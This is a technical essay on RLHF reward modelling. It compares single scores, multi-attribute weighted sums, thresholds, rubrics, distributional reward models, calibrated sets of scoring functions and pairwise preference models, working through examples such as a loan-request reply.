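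That reading is wrong in the small-improvement case. Suppose raters choose A+ over A 90% of the time and call both "about the same" as C. If every pair appears equally often and each tie counts as half a win, the fitted scores are about 0.58 for A+, 0 for C and −0.58 for A. These scores predict that A+ beats C 64% of the time and that C beats A equally often, although raters had no preference in either case. They also predict that A+ beats A only 76% of the time, when raters chose it 90% of the time.

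A rater who judges responses by a single score could also produce this pattern if she made more errors on dissimilar pairs. A and A+ are almost the same text, so she spots the improvement at once, while A and C differ in many ways and are hard to weigh against each other. This is Xing's uneven attention again, and choices alone don't show whether it or incomparability caused the pattern.

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, describes a project in which community organisations compared images of public spaces on six criteria, such as comfort and safety. The developers used majority votes to turn these judgements into simple pairwise preferences and trained an image generator on them. People preferred its images to the original model's more often than the reverse, but neutral verdicts, or ties, remained common. Mushkani writes that a neutral verdict might mean, among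 other things, a balanced trade-off, a lack of visible evidence or a disagreement that nobody should resolve by picking a winner. A developer would want to respond differently to each of these but couldn't tell them apart from the label.

### Training and combining several scores

Scoring each quality separately requires more detailed data than a single overall score. Raters can grade each quality, as in Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, which contain separate grades for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model with five outputs can learn to predict all five. Raters can instead choose the better of two responses on each quality, and a Bradley-Terry score can be fitted to each set of choices. Unlike grades, Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

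Most systems then combine the scores into a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

The weights $w_k$ usually add up to one. In the simplest version the developer fixes them for all prompts. That looks crude, because a poem and a tax question call for different qualities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, let the weights vary. They trained four reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with judgements of instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A small network reads the prompt and sets the weights. They then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters in several ways and had GPT-4o judge the results:

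| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good responses only | 34.1 | 48.5 | 7.71 |
| One reward model | 39.8 | 55.3 | 7.81 |
| Four reward models, equal weights | 44.8 | 44.2 | 7.20 |
| Four reward models, weights set by prompt | 50.4 | 63.5 | 7.93 |
| WPO, which trains directly on comparisons | 40.1 | 62.0 | 7.81 |

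Having four scores was no advantage in itself. With equal weights, the policy did better than the one trained with a single reward model on one benchmark. On the other two it did worse, and also fell below the model that had only imitated good responses. Varying the weights made it the best of these five models on all three benchmarks, but on Arena-Hard, WPO came within 1.5 points of it without using any attribute scores.

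These results are also compatible with using a single score. Once the network has read the prompt and set the weights, each response gets one number, and RLHF trains on that number. A single reward model that reads the prompt could in principle learn the same function. The attribute data seem to make that function easier to learn.

The method for finding the weights is also questionable. Liu and colleagues take the response that raters preferred, score it on each quality and give more weight to the qualities on which it scored highest. Suppose the preferred response scores 2 for truthfulness and 1 for helpfulness, and the rejected one scores 2 and 0. The responses differ only in helpfulness, yet with the simplest setting truthfulness gets 73% of the weight. The accompanying theorem is meant to show that the loss from varying weights vanishes with enough data. As printed, it states only that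 the loss is at least some quantity that vanishes, so the loss could still be large.

Users can also set the weights themselves. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the weights in the prompt, such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train one model to follow them, whereas the older approach trains a new model for every set of weights. It is hard to choose which weights to train on. Weights near an even split worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but humour and helpfulness required training near the extremes. Lee and colleagues therefore use a second algorithm to keep shifting the training weights towards those on which the model currently performs worst. On most of their tasks, this gave the best range of trade-offs among the methods they compared. It took about nine hours of GPU time, a tenth of the time needed to train separate models.

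A user who can set the weight of each quality can set the weight for harmlessness to zero. Allowing a zero weight may be acceptable for humour or length, but a developer who wants a safeguard needs something other than an adjustable weight.

### What a weighted sum can't pick

The sum itself has a limitation that no choice of weights removes. Suppose raters grade three answers to the loan question from 0 to 10 for tact and for thoroughness:

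| Answer | Tact | Thoroughness | Sum with weight $w$ on tact | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 10 | 0 | $10w$ | 0 |
| Exhaustive | 0 | 10 | $10(1-w)$ | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For any $w$, either the warm answer or the exhaustive one scores at least 5, so the balanced answer never wins. To win, it would need more than 5 on both qualities. With a 6 on each, it would win for any weight on tact between 0.4 and 0.6.

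Many users would choose the balanced answer anyway, because the warm one contains no advice and the exhaustive one would offend the friend. A score equal to the lower of the two grades is highest for the balanced answer. That score is still one number per response, so the problem is adding the grades rather than using a single number. In RLHF, if the starting model writes the three answers equally often and $\beta$ is 1, training on the equally weighted sum produces the balanced answer 16% of the time, while training on the lower grade produces it 96% of the time.

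Researchers usually describe this using the Pareto front, the set of options for which any gain on one quality means a loss on another. All three answers are on the front, since none beats another on both grades. Bao, Huang and colleagues object in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) that choosing the highest weighted sum never selects options where a front bends inwards, as this one does at the balanced answer.

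The objection to weighted sums doesn't always hold, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. A policy that gives the warm answer half the time and the exhaustive answer the other half averages 5 for tact and 5 for thoroughness, which beats the balanced answer on both. If a policy can mix responses freely, the front of average grades never bends inward, and the objection no longer applies. But every user of the mixed policy gets an answer with a grade of 0 for either tact or thoroughness. Whether the balanced answer is on the front therefore depends on whether we judge policies by their average grades or by the answers people read, and the charts in this literature generally plot averages.

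*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pull to the extremes in a simple game where agents could fish or gather wood. Across nine sets of weights, from 10% to 90% on wood, the agents trained on weighted sums collected mostly one thing. When each hour of fishing means giving up a fixed amount of wood, spending every hour on one activity gives the highest weighted sum, unless the weights make the two activities equally valuable. The paper adds a penalty for the gap between the average rewards and the weights the user asked for, so that the weights become a target. The agent trained with this penalty followed the requested balance, and the paper uses the same method to train language models.

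Taking the lower grade works only if grades on the two scales are comparable. If we subtract 5 from every thoroughness grade, the lower values become −5 for the warm answer, 0 for the exhaustive one and −1 for the balanced one, so the exhaustive answer wins. The ranking by weighted sum doesn't change, because every answer loses the same amount. Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary added constant for each quality and each prompt, so a tact score of 4 can't be compared with a thoroughness score of 4 until somebody fixes where each scale starts. Comparing responses on each quality is therefore enough for a weighted sum, but taking the lower score requires grades or an agreed reference response.

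### Thresholds and checklists

Bao and colleagues also object that in a weighted sum, a high score on one quality can hide a serious failure on another. They want firm limits for safety, law and privacy that no amount of helpfulness can override. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) develops a method along these lines for language models. It maximises one main objective while keeping the others above thresholds that the developer can adjust.

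In the loan example, a developer might ask for the most thorough answer with a tact grade of at least 3. Only the warm and balanced answers qualify, and the balanced one is more thorough. If the limit instead applies to the policy's average tact, the developer's best option is to give the warm answer 30% of the time and the exhaustive one 70% of the time, which averages exactly 3 for tact and 7 for thoroughness. This meets the limit, but seven in ten users get an answer with no tact at all. In the standard theory of constrained decisions, from which Agnihotri starts, limits apply to long-run averages. Such limits suit a factory's emissions better than a chatbot's advice on chest pain, because a good average doesn't help a user who gets a bad answer.

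A single score can also include a limit on every response. The developer can use thoroughness as the score and subtract 100 whenever tact falls below 3, so the balanced answer gets 4, the warm one 0 and the exhaustive one −90. Bowling and colleagues' example of helpfulness and safety showed that a limit on an average can't be written this way. A single score can therefore handle the kind of limit that protects individual users, provided the reward model measures tact accurately near the threshold.

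Rubrics divide the judgement further, into yes-or-no checks. A rubric for the loan question might check whether the answer offers words the user could send, allows for the friend being short of money, is quick to read and avoids threats. A rater or a judge model answers each check, and the score is the share passed. The checks can be tailored to each prompt, so nobody has to find one list of qualities that fits both poems and tax questions. A yes-or-no question is also easier to answer consistently than "how tactful is this, from 0 to 10?"

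However, adding up the checks again lets an answer make up for a serious failure by passing other checks. An answer that tells the user to threaten the friend can pass the other three checks and score 0.75, while a polite answer that passes two scores 0.5. A developer can prevent this by requiring an answer to pass the check on threats before the others count. Someone then has to decide which checks to require, and for many prompts that is harder than deciding whether an answer passes them.

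### Doesn't the choice settle it anyway?

Defenders of a single score can reasonably reply that separate scores only postpone combining them into one. A chatbot normally shows one response, so a system with several scores must still choose which response to put first, and any consistent way of choosing amounts to a ranking.

The theory of incomplete preferences partly supports the defenders. A 2002 version of Dubra and colleagues' paper proves that, under the same axioms, there is always a single utility that ranks one option above another whenever the person strictly prefers it, and gives two options the same value whenever she is truly indifferent. The proof scales the utilities in the set and adds them up. In the loan user's table, simply adding the columns gives A 9, A+ 10, C 9 and C+ 10. No other response beats the one with the highest total on every utility, so a system that follows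 the total never makes a choice she would call a mistake.

Refusing to rank can also do harm. Suppose a chatbot revises its own drafts and accepts any change that the user wouldn't consider worse. It could replace A+ with C and then C with A, leaving the user with a draft she likes less than the original. Philosophers have the same worry about a person who drifts between careers. Broome argues that someone who chose law over music has also turned down every lesser career in music, and should stick to that unless she disowns the earlier choice. Chang argues that a person can commit herself to one of two options that are on a par, which gives her a new reason to stay with it. Anyone who follows either piece of advice will then behave much as if she had ranked the options.

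For a single choice, the defence succeeds as long as the score isn't restricted to a weighted sum of the qualities. It doesn't follow that the ranking belongs in the reward model. The loan user's total puts A+ a full point above C, though she doesn't prefer it, and nobody can tell from the totals which differences reflect her preferences and which come from the addition. If we double the tact column before adding, A gets 15 and C gets 12, and this total fits her preferences just as well. RLHF would treat the invented three-point gap like any other and, with $\beta$ at 1, multiply the ratio of A to C in the policy's responses by about 20.

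Separate scores let a developer decide how to weight each quality later, after learning more about the user. A user who has to answer her friend in five minutes needs tact and brevity, while one planning a difficult conversation for the weekend needs thoroughness. A single score that takes the user's purpose as an input could also serve both users, but it would need comparisons made with each purpose in mind, whereas separate scores need only new weights.

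A chatbot also doesn't always have to choose one response. Maximising the single utility yields one acceptable response, whereas the full set of utilities identifies all of them. If two very different responses remain, the chatbot can show both or ask the user a question first. Asking the loan user "Do you want something to send tonight?" would help the chatbot choose more than any set of weights would.

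### The price of several scores

Separate scores also help developers find out what went wrong. Bao and colleagues tested four models on 91 prompts that involved conflicting aims, disagreement between the people affected or missing information. They checked whether each response recognised the problem and dealt with it suitably, for example by asking whether a user had permission to test a computer system. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses did so fully, and 27.2% did so at least in part. Some of the others were cautious or factually precise and would look fine in an overall rating. The researchers built the prompts to expose such failures, so the rates don't measure how common the failures are in everyday use.

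Separate scores also let people judge what they know about. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, give the example of a robot that picks things up. Anyone can see whether it put the object in the right place, but it takes an expert to judge whether the grip will wear out the robot's hand. They trained one reward model for each of several teachers with conflicting preferences and compared this with pooling all the feedback. In four simulated tasks, including closing a drawer and running, using separate reward models gave results closer to those from training on the true rewards. Similarly, a doctor could judge the medical content of a response and a patient its clarity, without either having to imagine the other's point of view. However, the experiment involved no language, and trading off the teachers' scores remained a separate problem.

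The first drawback of scoring each quality separately is that the scores cover only the qualities on a list. In the public-space project that Mushkani describes, participants proposed 634 concepts, and workshops reduced them to six. A quality that isn't on the list gets no score, so training doesn't reward the policy for preserving it. An overall comparison is better here because a rater can respond to a funny joke or a patronising tone even if nobody thought of it in advance.

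Adding a quality can also lower a model's scores on the others. Liu and colleagues trained a model with about 7 billion parameters on helpfulness and harmlessness, and then on both plus humour, with equal weights each time. In the units of their reward models, adding humour cut helpfulness from 2.10 to 1.28 and harmlessness from 0.57 to 0.47. Part of the drop is a real trade-off, since a funny answer to a practical question may be less useful, and part is due to each original quality having a third of the weight instead of half.

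Finally, the qualities overlap. Raters who like a response tend to score it higher on everything, and a factual error usually makes a response less helpful. If two of three equally weighted scores measure nearly the same quality, that quality gets two thirds of the weight without anyone choosing this. UltraFeedback's truthfulness and honesty are similar enough for this to be a risk. With equal weights, they would make up half the total, which may be one reason equal weights did so badly on two of the three benchmarks. Merging overlapping qualities avoids the double counting but hides cases where they differ, such as a response that sincerely admits uncertainty and then gets the facts wrong.

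## What does a range of scores per response add?

Scoring each quality separately requires a list of qualities, and raters may disagree for reasons not on the list. A reward model can instead give each response a range of scores on one scale. The range is narrow for a response that nearly everyone finds mediocre and wide for one that some people love and others hate, even if both have the same average.

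### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this approach in December 2023 to detect hidden context, and called it distributional preference learning. It treats each comparison as two random draws, one from each response's range, and the response with the higher draw wins.

In the mean-and-variance version, the reward model gives each response a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and its range is a normal distribution. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, so A wins with probability

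$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. As in Bradley-Terry training, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice. If every response had the same $\sigma$, this would be Thurstone's model from 1927.

Suppose the warm response A to the loan question has a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the blunt response B has a mean score of 0.3. If B's standard deviation is also 0.5, the model predicts that A wins 84% of comparisons. If B's standard deviation is 1.0 instead, the prediction falls to 73%. The wider range raises the loss from 0.18 to 0.31 when A wins, but lowers it from 1.83 to 1.33 when B wins. With everything else fixed, the wider range therefore fits better if A wins less than about 79% of the time.

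The categorical version drops the bell shape. The developer fixes a list of evenly spaced scores, and the reward model gives each response a probability for each score on the list. With $p_A(i)$ as the probability that A gets score $i$,

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{i > j} p_A(i)\,p_B(j) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_A(i)\,p_B(i)$$

The second sum counts a tie as half a win, and the loss has the same form as before. This version can give a response's scores two peaks, one for the people who love it and one for the people who hate it.

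To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt r-squared from ordinary regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average variance within a range}}$$

If the scores for responses A, B and C have means of 1.0, 0.3 and −0.5 and standard deviations of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, the variance of the means is 0.38 and the average variance within a response's range is 0.50. The resulting $r^2$ is 0.43, so the text of the responses accounts for 43% of the variation in scores. The method attributes the other 57% to hidden context.

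### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the same helpfulness and harmlessness judgements that they had used to train single scores.

| Training data | $r^2$, mean-and-variance version | $r^2$, categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgements | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness judgements | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture. But a value of 0.53 means mixed criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other, so a developer can't interpret a value on its own.

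They then repeated their test with pairs of safe and harmful responses. They ranked the responses by their means and also by the 0.01 quantile, the score that a draw falls below only 1% of the time.

| Reward model trained on both criteria | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
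| Mean-and-variance, ranked by 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range of scores did not help by itself, since ranking responses by the mean of the range was worse than using a single score. Ranking by a low quantile helped because a harmful response that does what the user asked scores well on helpfulness but terribly on harmlessness, so the bottom of its range is very low. The test had only 187 pairs, and the improvement from 25.1% to 13.4% is a difference of 22 pairs.

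Ranking by a low quantile penalises any response that people disagree about, whether or not it is harmful. Including the Pell Grant information does more good on average than leaving it out. But a low quantile would score including it at −1, its value to the high-income majority, and leaving it out at 0. The rule that blocks a dangerous answer would therefore also withhold this information from the students who need it.

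### Later distributional models

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a categorical model that needs no new output layer. A language model rates a response from 1 to 9, and the probabilities it gives to the nine digits form the range. With the same 32-billion-parameter base model, this training beat Bradley-Terry training by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points on each benchmark. The final score is still the mean of the range. Using the most probable digit instead lowered performance by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because it produced many ties.

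The researchers also labelled responses as good, normal or bad and trained the model to place them in the top, middle or bottom three ratings, respectively. On one benchmark, this cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2%. Labels like these give the scale a fixed meaning, which comparisons alone cannot do.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about the shape of the range. Its reward model turns random noise into a score, and repeating this 32 times gives a sample of the range. The researchers compared these samples with ratings from a dataset in which several people rated each response from 0 to 4. For 43.5% of responses, the helpfulness ratings were at least two points apart.

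The distribution of sampled scores had more than one peak for 37.6% of responses whose ratings were within a point of each other, 55.5% of those whose ratings were at least two points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. Multiple peaks therefore reflect disagreement to some extent, but they are weak evidence of it because they are also common when raters nearly agree.

The ranges were most useful when the reward model could decline to judge. Setting aside the 30% of pairs whose ranges were hardest to tell apart raised accuracy on helpfulness comparisons from 80.8% to 88.1%. When the model had to choose the best of several responses every time, ranking them by their mean score minus 0.4 standard deviations improved results by less than 0.4 points. This is a much smaller benefit than Siththaranjan and colleagues found, perhaps because ordinary benchmarks contain fewer cases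 where two criteria conflict sharply.

### Why is a range wide?

A range can be wide because raters disagree with each other, because individual raters waver, or because the reward model has seen too few similar responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed their method to capture hidden context, not a lack of data, so their ranges can stay wide even with unlimited comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* interprets the same width both as the model's uncertainty and as disagreement between raters. Developers need to know why a range is wide. If data are lacking, they should collect more, but if users want different things, the chatbot may need to ask what the current user wants.

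More comparisons of the same kind can reduce only the width that comes from a lack of data. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two responses cannot separate lasting disagreement from momentary wavering, or from ties that a forced choice conceals. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B. Any of these populations could be responsible:

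| Population | Two raters disagree | One rater gives two different answers | Choose "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps with firm preferences | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Half choose A 80% of the time, half 20% | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Asking the same rater twice distinguishes the camps from the waverers, and a "neither" button identifies the people with no preference. If $p$ is a rater's own probability of choosing A, then

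$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = 2\,\text{Var}(p)$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two raters disagree, $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one rater's two answers differ, and the variance is taken across raters. In the last row of the table, the gap is 18 percentage points, so the variance is 0.09 and raters' probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3.

The formula assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first. A rater who remembers the first answer will look more decided than she is, and a mood that continues through both answers will look like a lasting preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, with 512 anonymous choices for every pair. Most real datasets have one choice per pair, so a developer would probably repeat questions for only a small part of the data.

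Shirali and colleagues prove that if the data don't show who made each choice, none of the usual kinds of estimator can reliably recover how much the difference in value between two responses varies across raters. Distributional preference learning produces ranges of scores from such data only by making further assumptions, most importantly that the scores drawn for the two responses in a comparison are independent.

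The assumption that the two responses' scores are independent is often wrong, because the same rater judges both. Suppose half of raters value A at 1 and half at 0, and every rater values A+, a slightly polished version, 0.1 higher than A. Every rater prefers A+, but if the two scores were drawn independently, A+ would win only 75% of the time. To predict the real choices, the reward model would have to give A and A+ ranges that don't overlap, which would hide how much people disagree about both.

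### Which preferences can ranges express?

With normal distributions, the response with the higher mean always wins a majority, because the formula gives a probability above one half exactly when $\mu_A$ exceeds $\mu_B$. The means put all the responses in one order, so the mean-and-variance version can't represent a cycle.

A model that gives each response a range of scores can still fit some choices that Bradley-Terry scores get wrong. In the earlier example, A beat both B and C by 60% to 40% and B beat C by 90% to 10%, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranked B first. If A has a mean score of 25.3 and a standard deviation of 100, while B and C have means of 0 and −1.8 and standard deviations of 1, the model ranks A first. It predicts that A beats B 60% of the time and C 61% of the time, and that B beats C 90% of the time.

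However, the distance between these means is useless as a measure of strength of preference. If a developer used the means as scores in RLHF with $\beta = 1$, A's lead of 25.3 would multiply its probability relative to B's by about 100 billion, even though 40% of raters prefer B.

The categorical version can represent cycles. Suppose each response is a three-sided die, and a comparison rolls two of them:

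| Response | Equally likely scores | Mean | Lowest score | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 2 | B, in 5 of 9 rolls |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | 1 | C, in 5 of 9 rolls |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 3 | A, in 5 of 9 rolls |

A wins five of its nine pairings with B, because its 9 beats all three of B's scores and its 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1. The other two contests work the same way. The three ranges represent the cycle, but a developer who reduces each range to one number for training loses it. For example, the means are all 5, and ranking by the lowest score puts C first.

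Drawing each response's score independently can produce only fairly weak cycles. With three responses, at least one of the majorities must be 61.8% or less. The loan user's three moods gave her a cycle with two-thirds majorities, which independent draws can't produce. Her mood affects how she values all three responses at once, so her scores for them are not independent.

### Sets of scoring functions

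A set of complete scoring functions avoids this problem. One function per mood reproduces the loan user's choices exactly, and functions for two camps that disagree about A can both score A+ above A.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn such sets without knowing who the raters are. They call a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of functions that prefer A matches the share of raters who do:

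$$\sum_j w_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(A) > r_j(B)] = P(A \succ B)$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of function $r_j$, the weights add up to one, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A set's error is the average squared difference between the two sides.

A small set of scoring functions can come close to the true shares for the same reason that a small opinion poll can. If we drew $k$ raters at random and weighted their scoring functions equally, the expected squared error would be at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five functions would therefore typically be within about 10 percentage points of the true shares, however large the population. But nobody can observe the raters' functions, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They instead train one function at a time,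 each on the errors left by the earlier ones, and then readjust the weights.

They tested this on four datasets with several judgements per pair, three from people and one from models. On pairs from new prompts, sets of two to four functions had a lower error than any single score could achieve, and the gains levelled off at around six functions. But the comparison assumes that a single score predicts every rater will choose the response it ranks higher. If raters split 63% to 37%, the squared error of that prediction is $0.37^2$, or about 0.14, whereas a Bradley-Terry score can predict 63% and have no error. The test therefore doesn't show that sets predict choice shares better than an ordinary reward model.

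A set adds several consistent points of view, each of which can train its own policy. A chatbot could then show one answer from each policy, let the user choose a policy, or pick one at random in proportion to the weights.

### Can we find the groups?

A calibrated set doesn't necessarily match the groups in the population. Suppose raters split evenly on every pair among responses A, B and C. Half of them might rank the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Or half might rank them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B. Both cases give a perfectly calibrated set, but policies trained on the first set would write A and C, while policies trained on the second would write A and B. The pairwise choices are the same in both cases, so they don't show which policies users would want.

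Asking raters for their favourite of the three would distinguish the two populations, because nobody in the first would name B and nobody in the second would name C. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that this works much more generally, assuming that each rater's score is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that differ from person to person. If each person makes only one choice between two responses, the distribution of weights can't be determined, even with an unlimited number of people.

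Their proof uses two equal camps with opposite weights. For any pair of responses, one camp chooses the first with probability $\sigma(d)$ and the other with probability $\sigma(-d)$. These add up to one, so the average is one half whatever the weights are. Suppose the camps have weights of 2 and −2 on warmth, and three responses have a warmth of −1, 0 and 1. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if nobody cared about warmth. But when raters choose among all three, they pick the middle response only 12% of the time, compared with 33% if nobody cared.

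Chidambaram and colleagues build on a theorem from econometrics to show that asking each person to choose once among three responses is enough to recover the distribution of weights. The result requires unlimited raters, enough variety in the responses, and raters who choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula for several options. Near-duplicate responses can make even one person's choices violate that formula. The result also gives only the distribution of weights in the population, not the weights of any particular user.

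As an alternative to collecting choices among three responses, a developer can record which choices came from the same rater and use them to sort raters into groups. Chidambaram and colleagues start with several copies of a policy, one for each group. They estimate the probability that each rater belongs to each group from how well that group's copy predicts the rater's choices, retrain each copy with more weight on its group's likely members, and repeat. Suppose a rater makes three choices, and one copy gives each a probability of 0.8 while another gives each 0.4. The probabilities of all three choices together are then 0.512 and 0.064. If the groups are equal in size, the rater has an 89% probability of belonging to the first group.

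### One score per group or per user

Once each group has its own score, a chatbot that doesn't know who is asking still needs one policy for everyone. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, learns several reward models and trains the policy to raise the lowest score that any group receives. This method is open to the objection from Shirali and colleagues that comparisons can't show who is worst off.

In the grant example, both groups score 0 without the information. With it, low-income students score 10 and the others −1. The method leaves the information out because the lowest score is higher without it. Subtracting 20 from all the low-income students' scores doesn't change their choices, but the lowest score is then −20 without the information and −10 with it, so the method includes it.

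Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret of any group, where regret is how far a group falls short of what its own best policy would give it. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores doesn't change its regret. Leaving out the information gives low-income students a regret of 10, while including it gives the others a regret of 1, so the policy should usually include it. If we ignore the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy includes it 10 times in 11, which gives each group an average regret of 0.91. Comparing regret between groups still requires a common unit. With Bradley-Terry scores, the unit depends on how reliably people choose, so a group that answers carelessly will seem to have weaker preferences.

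A developer can also learn a separate score for each user. Shirali and colleagues consider this impractical with limited data, and Halpern and colleagues warn that it could create echo chambers. Sharing most of the reward model across users makes individual scores more feasible. If everyone's score is a weighted sum of the same few features, the developer needs to learn only a few weights for a new user, though those features may miss what makes her preferences unusual.

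A personal score helps more when each rater's choices are more consistent. In the last row of the earlier table, half the raters choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. One shared score can predict only 50% of these choices, while a personal score for each rater can predict 80%.

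## Can a model compare responses without scoring them?

A score or a range describes one response, regardless of what it is compared with. A pairwise preference model takes two responses and predicts the share of raters who would choose the first. Its predictions for different pairs don't have to fit on one scale, so it can represent the loan user's cycle or any other set of choice shares.

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) built such a model from a 3-billion-parameter language model. They showed it a text with two summaries, asked which summary was better, and turned one of its outputs into a probability. They then trained it on 92,820 human comparisons.

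With enough data, a preference model's prediction for A against B depends only on how raters compare those two responses. A fitted score also depends on which other responses were in the pool, so adding near-copies or comparing some pairs more often than others can change a ranking. Munos and colleagues add that when the policy changes, developers can keep a preference model and extend it with new data, but must refit a reward model. With limited data, a preference model still predicts familiar kinds of pairs better than unfamiliar ones.

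The main drawback of comparing responses in pairs is the amount of computation. Scoring 64 responses takes 64 readings, but comparing every pair takes 2,016, and K responses require K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. The order of the two responses also affects the prediction. According to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, shuffling the order during training helps, but the predictions remain highly asymmetric. A model that gives 60% to whichever response comes first will predict that most raters prefer A to B when A comes first, and B to A when B comes first. Averaging over both orders removes the contradiction but doubles the number of readings to 4,032.

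### One vector per response

The General Preference Model, which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduces, avoids most of this cost. It reads each response once and gives it a vector, or list of numbers. In the smallest version, A gets $(a_1, a_2)$, B gets $(b_1, b_2)$, and the log-odds that A beats B are

$$s(A \succ B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1, \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s(A \succ B)\big)$$

Swapping A and B changes the sign of $s$, so the two probabilities add up to one. Geometrically, $s$ is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from A's vector to B's.

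Suppose the three loan responses have arrows of length 1, with A pointing at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.866, and $\sigma(0.866)$ is 0.70, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Multiplying every $s$ by 0.8 lowers these rates to two-thirds, which matches the majorities of the loan user's moods. The model learns a multiplier of this kind from the prompt.

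The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every response has 1 as its second number, so $s$ is $a_1 - b_1$, the difference between two scores. For longer vectors, $s$ is the sum of several such terms, one for each pair of numbers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that vectors of 2K numbers can reproduce any log-odds among K responses. There are still K(K − 1)/2 pairs to compare, but each comparison takes only a few multiplications once the language model has read the K responses.

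Two numbers per response are not enough when a fourth response, D, beats every response in a cycle of A, B and C. All three of their arrows would have to lie less than half a turn ahead of D's, which is impossible when they are 120 degrees apart. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* and show that four numbers can be enough. They also argue that vectors of any fixed dimension fail for some cycles, but their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance. It therefore shows only that, for some choices of those vectors, no other vector can beat them all.

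### A score plus a cyclic part

Huang and colleagues propose a model that gives each response both a score and a vector:

$$s(A \succ B) = (r_A - r_B) + (a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1)$$

The vectors have length 1, so before any rescaling the second part lies between −1 and 1. If D's score is 2 higher than the scores of A, B and C, its log-odds of beating each of them are at least 1, so it wins at least 73% of the time, even if the other three form a cycle.

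Any set of log-odds can be split in this way. A response's score is its average log-odds against the whole pool, itself included, and the cyclic part is whatever remains. We can apply this to the earlier example in which A beats both B and C by 60% to 40% and B beats C by 90% to 10%:

| Pair | Share | Log-odds | Part from the scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 0.41 | −0.33 | 0.73 |
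| B over C | 90% | 2.20 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| C over A | 40% | −0.41 | −1.14 | 0.73 |

The majority preferences here form no cycle, but the cyclic part is still large. The scores alone rank B above A, and the cyclic part corrects this. A cyclic part can therefore improve a model even if raters never produce a cycle, because it captures every departure from the Bradley-Terry formula.

The split is less clean in a trained model. The theory requires the vectors to average to zero, but they averaged about (0.13, −0.51) in one model that Huang and colleagues trained. The researchers acknowledge that the vectors may also encode some of the ordinary ranking.

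### A game between two policies

A preference model doesn't say which response to write when each one loses to another. Nash learning from human feedback answers this with a game. Two policies each write a response to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that raters prefer its response. Training looks for the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

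The game is symmetric, so the solution wins at least half the time against any rival.

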